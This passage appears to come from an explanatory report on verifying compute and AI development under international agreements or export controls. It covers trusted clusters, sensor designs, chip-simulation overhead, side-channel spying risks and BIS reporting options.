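AI developers would be especially reluctant to show a rival state their model weights, training data and code, which are among their most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues think joint control could solve this. In a "trusted cluster", the verifier would supply and secure the computers, while the inspected state would control everything that left the building, perhaps allowing out only a "pass" or "fail". For sensors, both sides would agree on a simple, public design, and the inspected state could take random samples apart to look for hidden functions. Inspectors would read the logs on site under supervision, as they do in nuclear inspections.

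Cankaya and colleagues designed their device so that the two sides would not have to trust the same processor. A passive splitter in the optical cable would give the operator a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the operator could confirm that only the agreed hashes left the site.

Scher and Thiergart are less optimistic, calling mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". To repeat an operator's work, a verifier may need the same type of chip, and Chinese inspectors might be as wary of an American chip as American inspectors would be of a Huawei one. Simulating the chip on trusted hardware would avoid this problem, but an expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated the computing overhead at around 10,000 times.

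Sensors could also be used for spying. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals to recover the structure and weights of AI models, and other work that reconstructed users' text from a model's internal activity. Less detailed measurements may reduce the risk. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier was almost as accurate when they kept only one in 256 of its 10 million readings a second. A meter that takes two readings a second for the whole building should reveal much less secret information, but it would also provide less information about individual chips. None of the power experiments measured how much secret information remains at each level of detail.

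Export licences could require less disclosure than a treaty between rivals. Besides asking providers for chip counts, BIS could have them classify their customers' work and report only the classification. Chinese customers would not have to hand over their models, but BIS would have to trust the provider's measurements or verify them independently.
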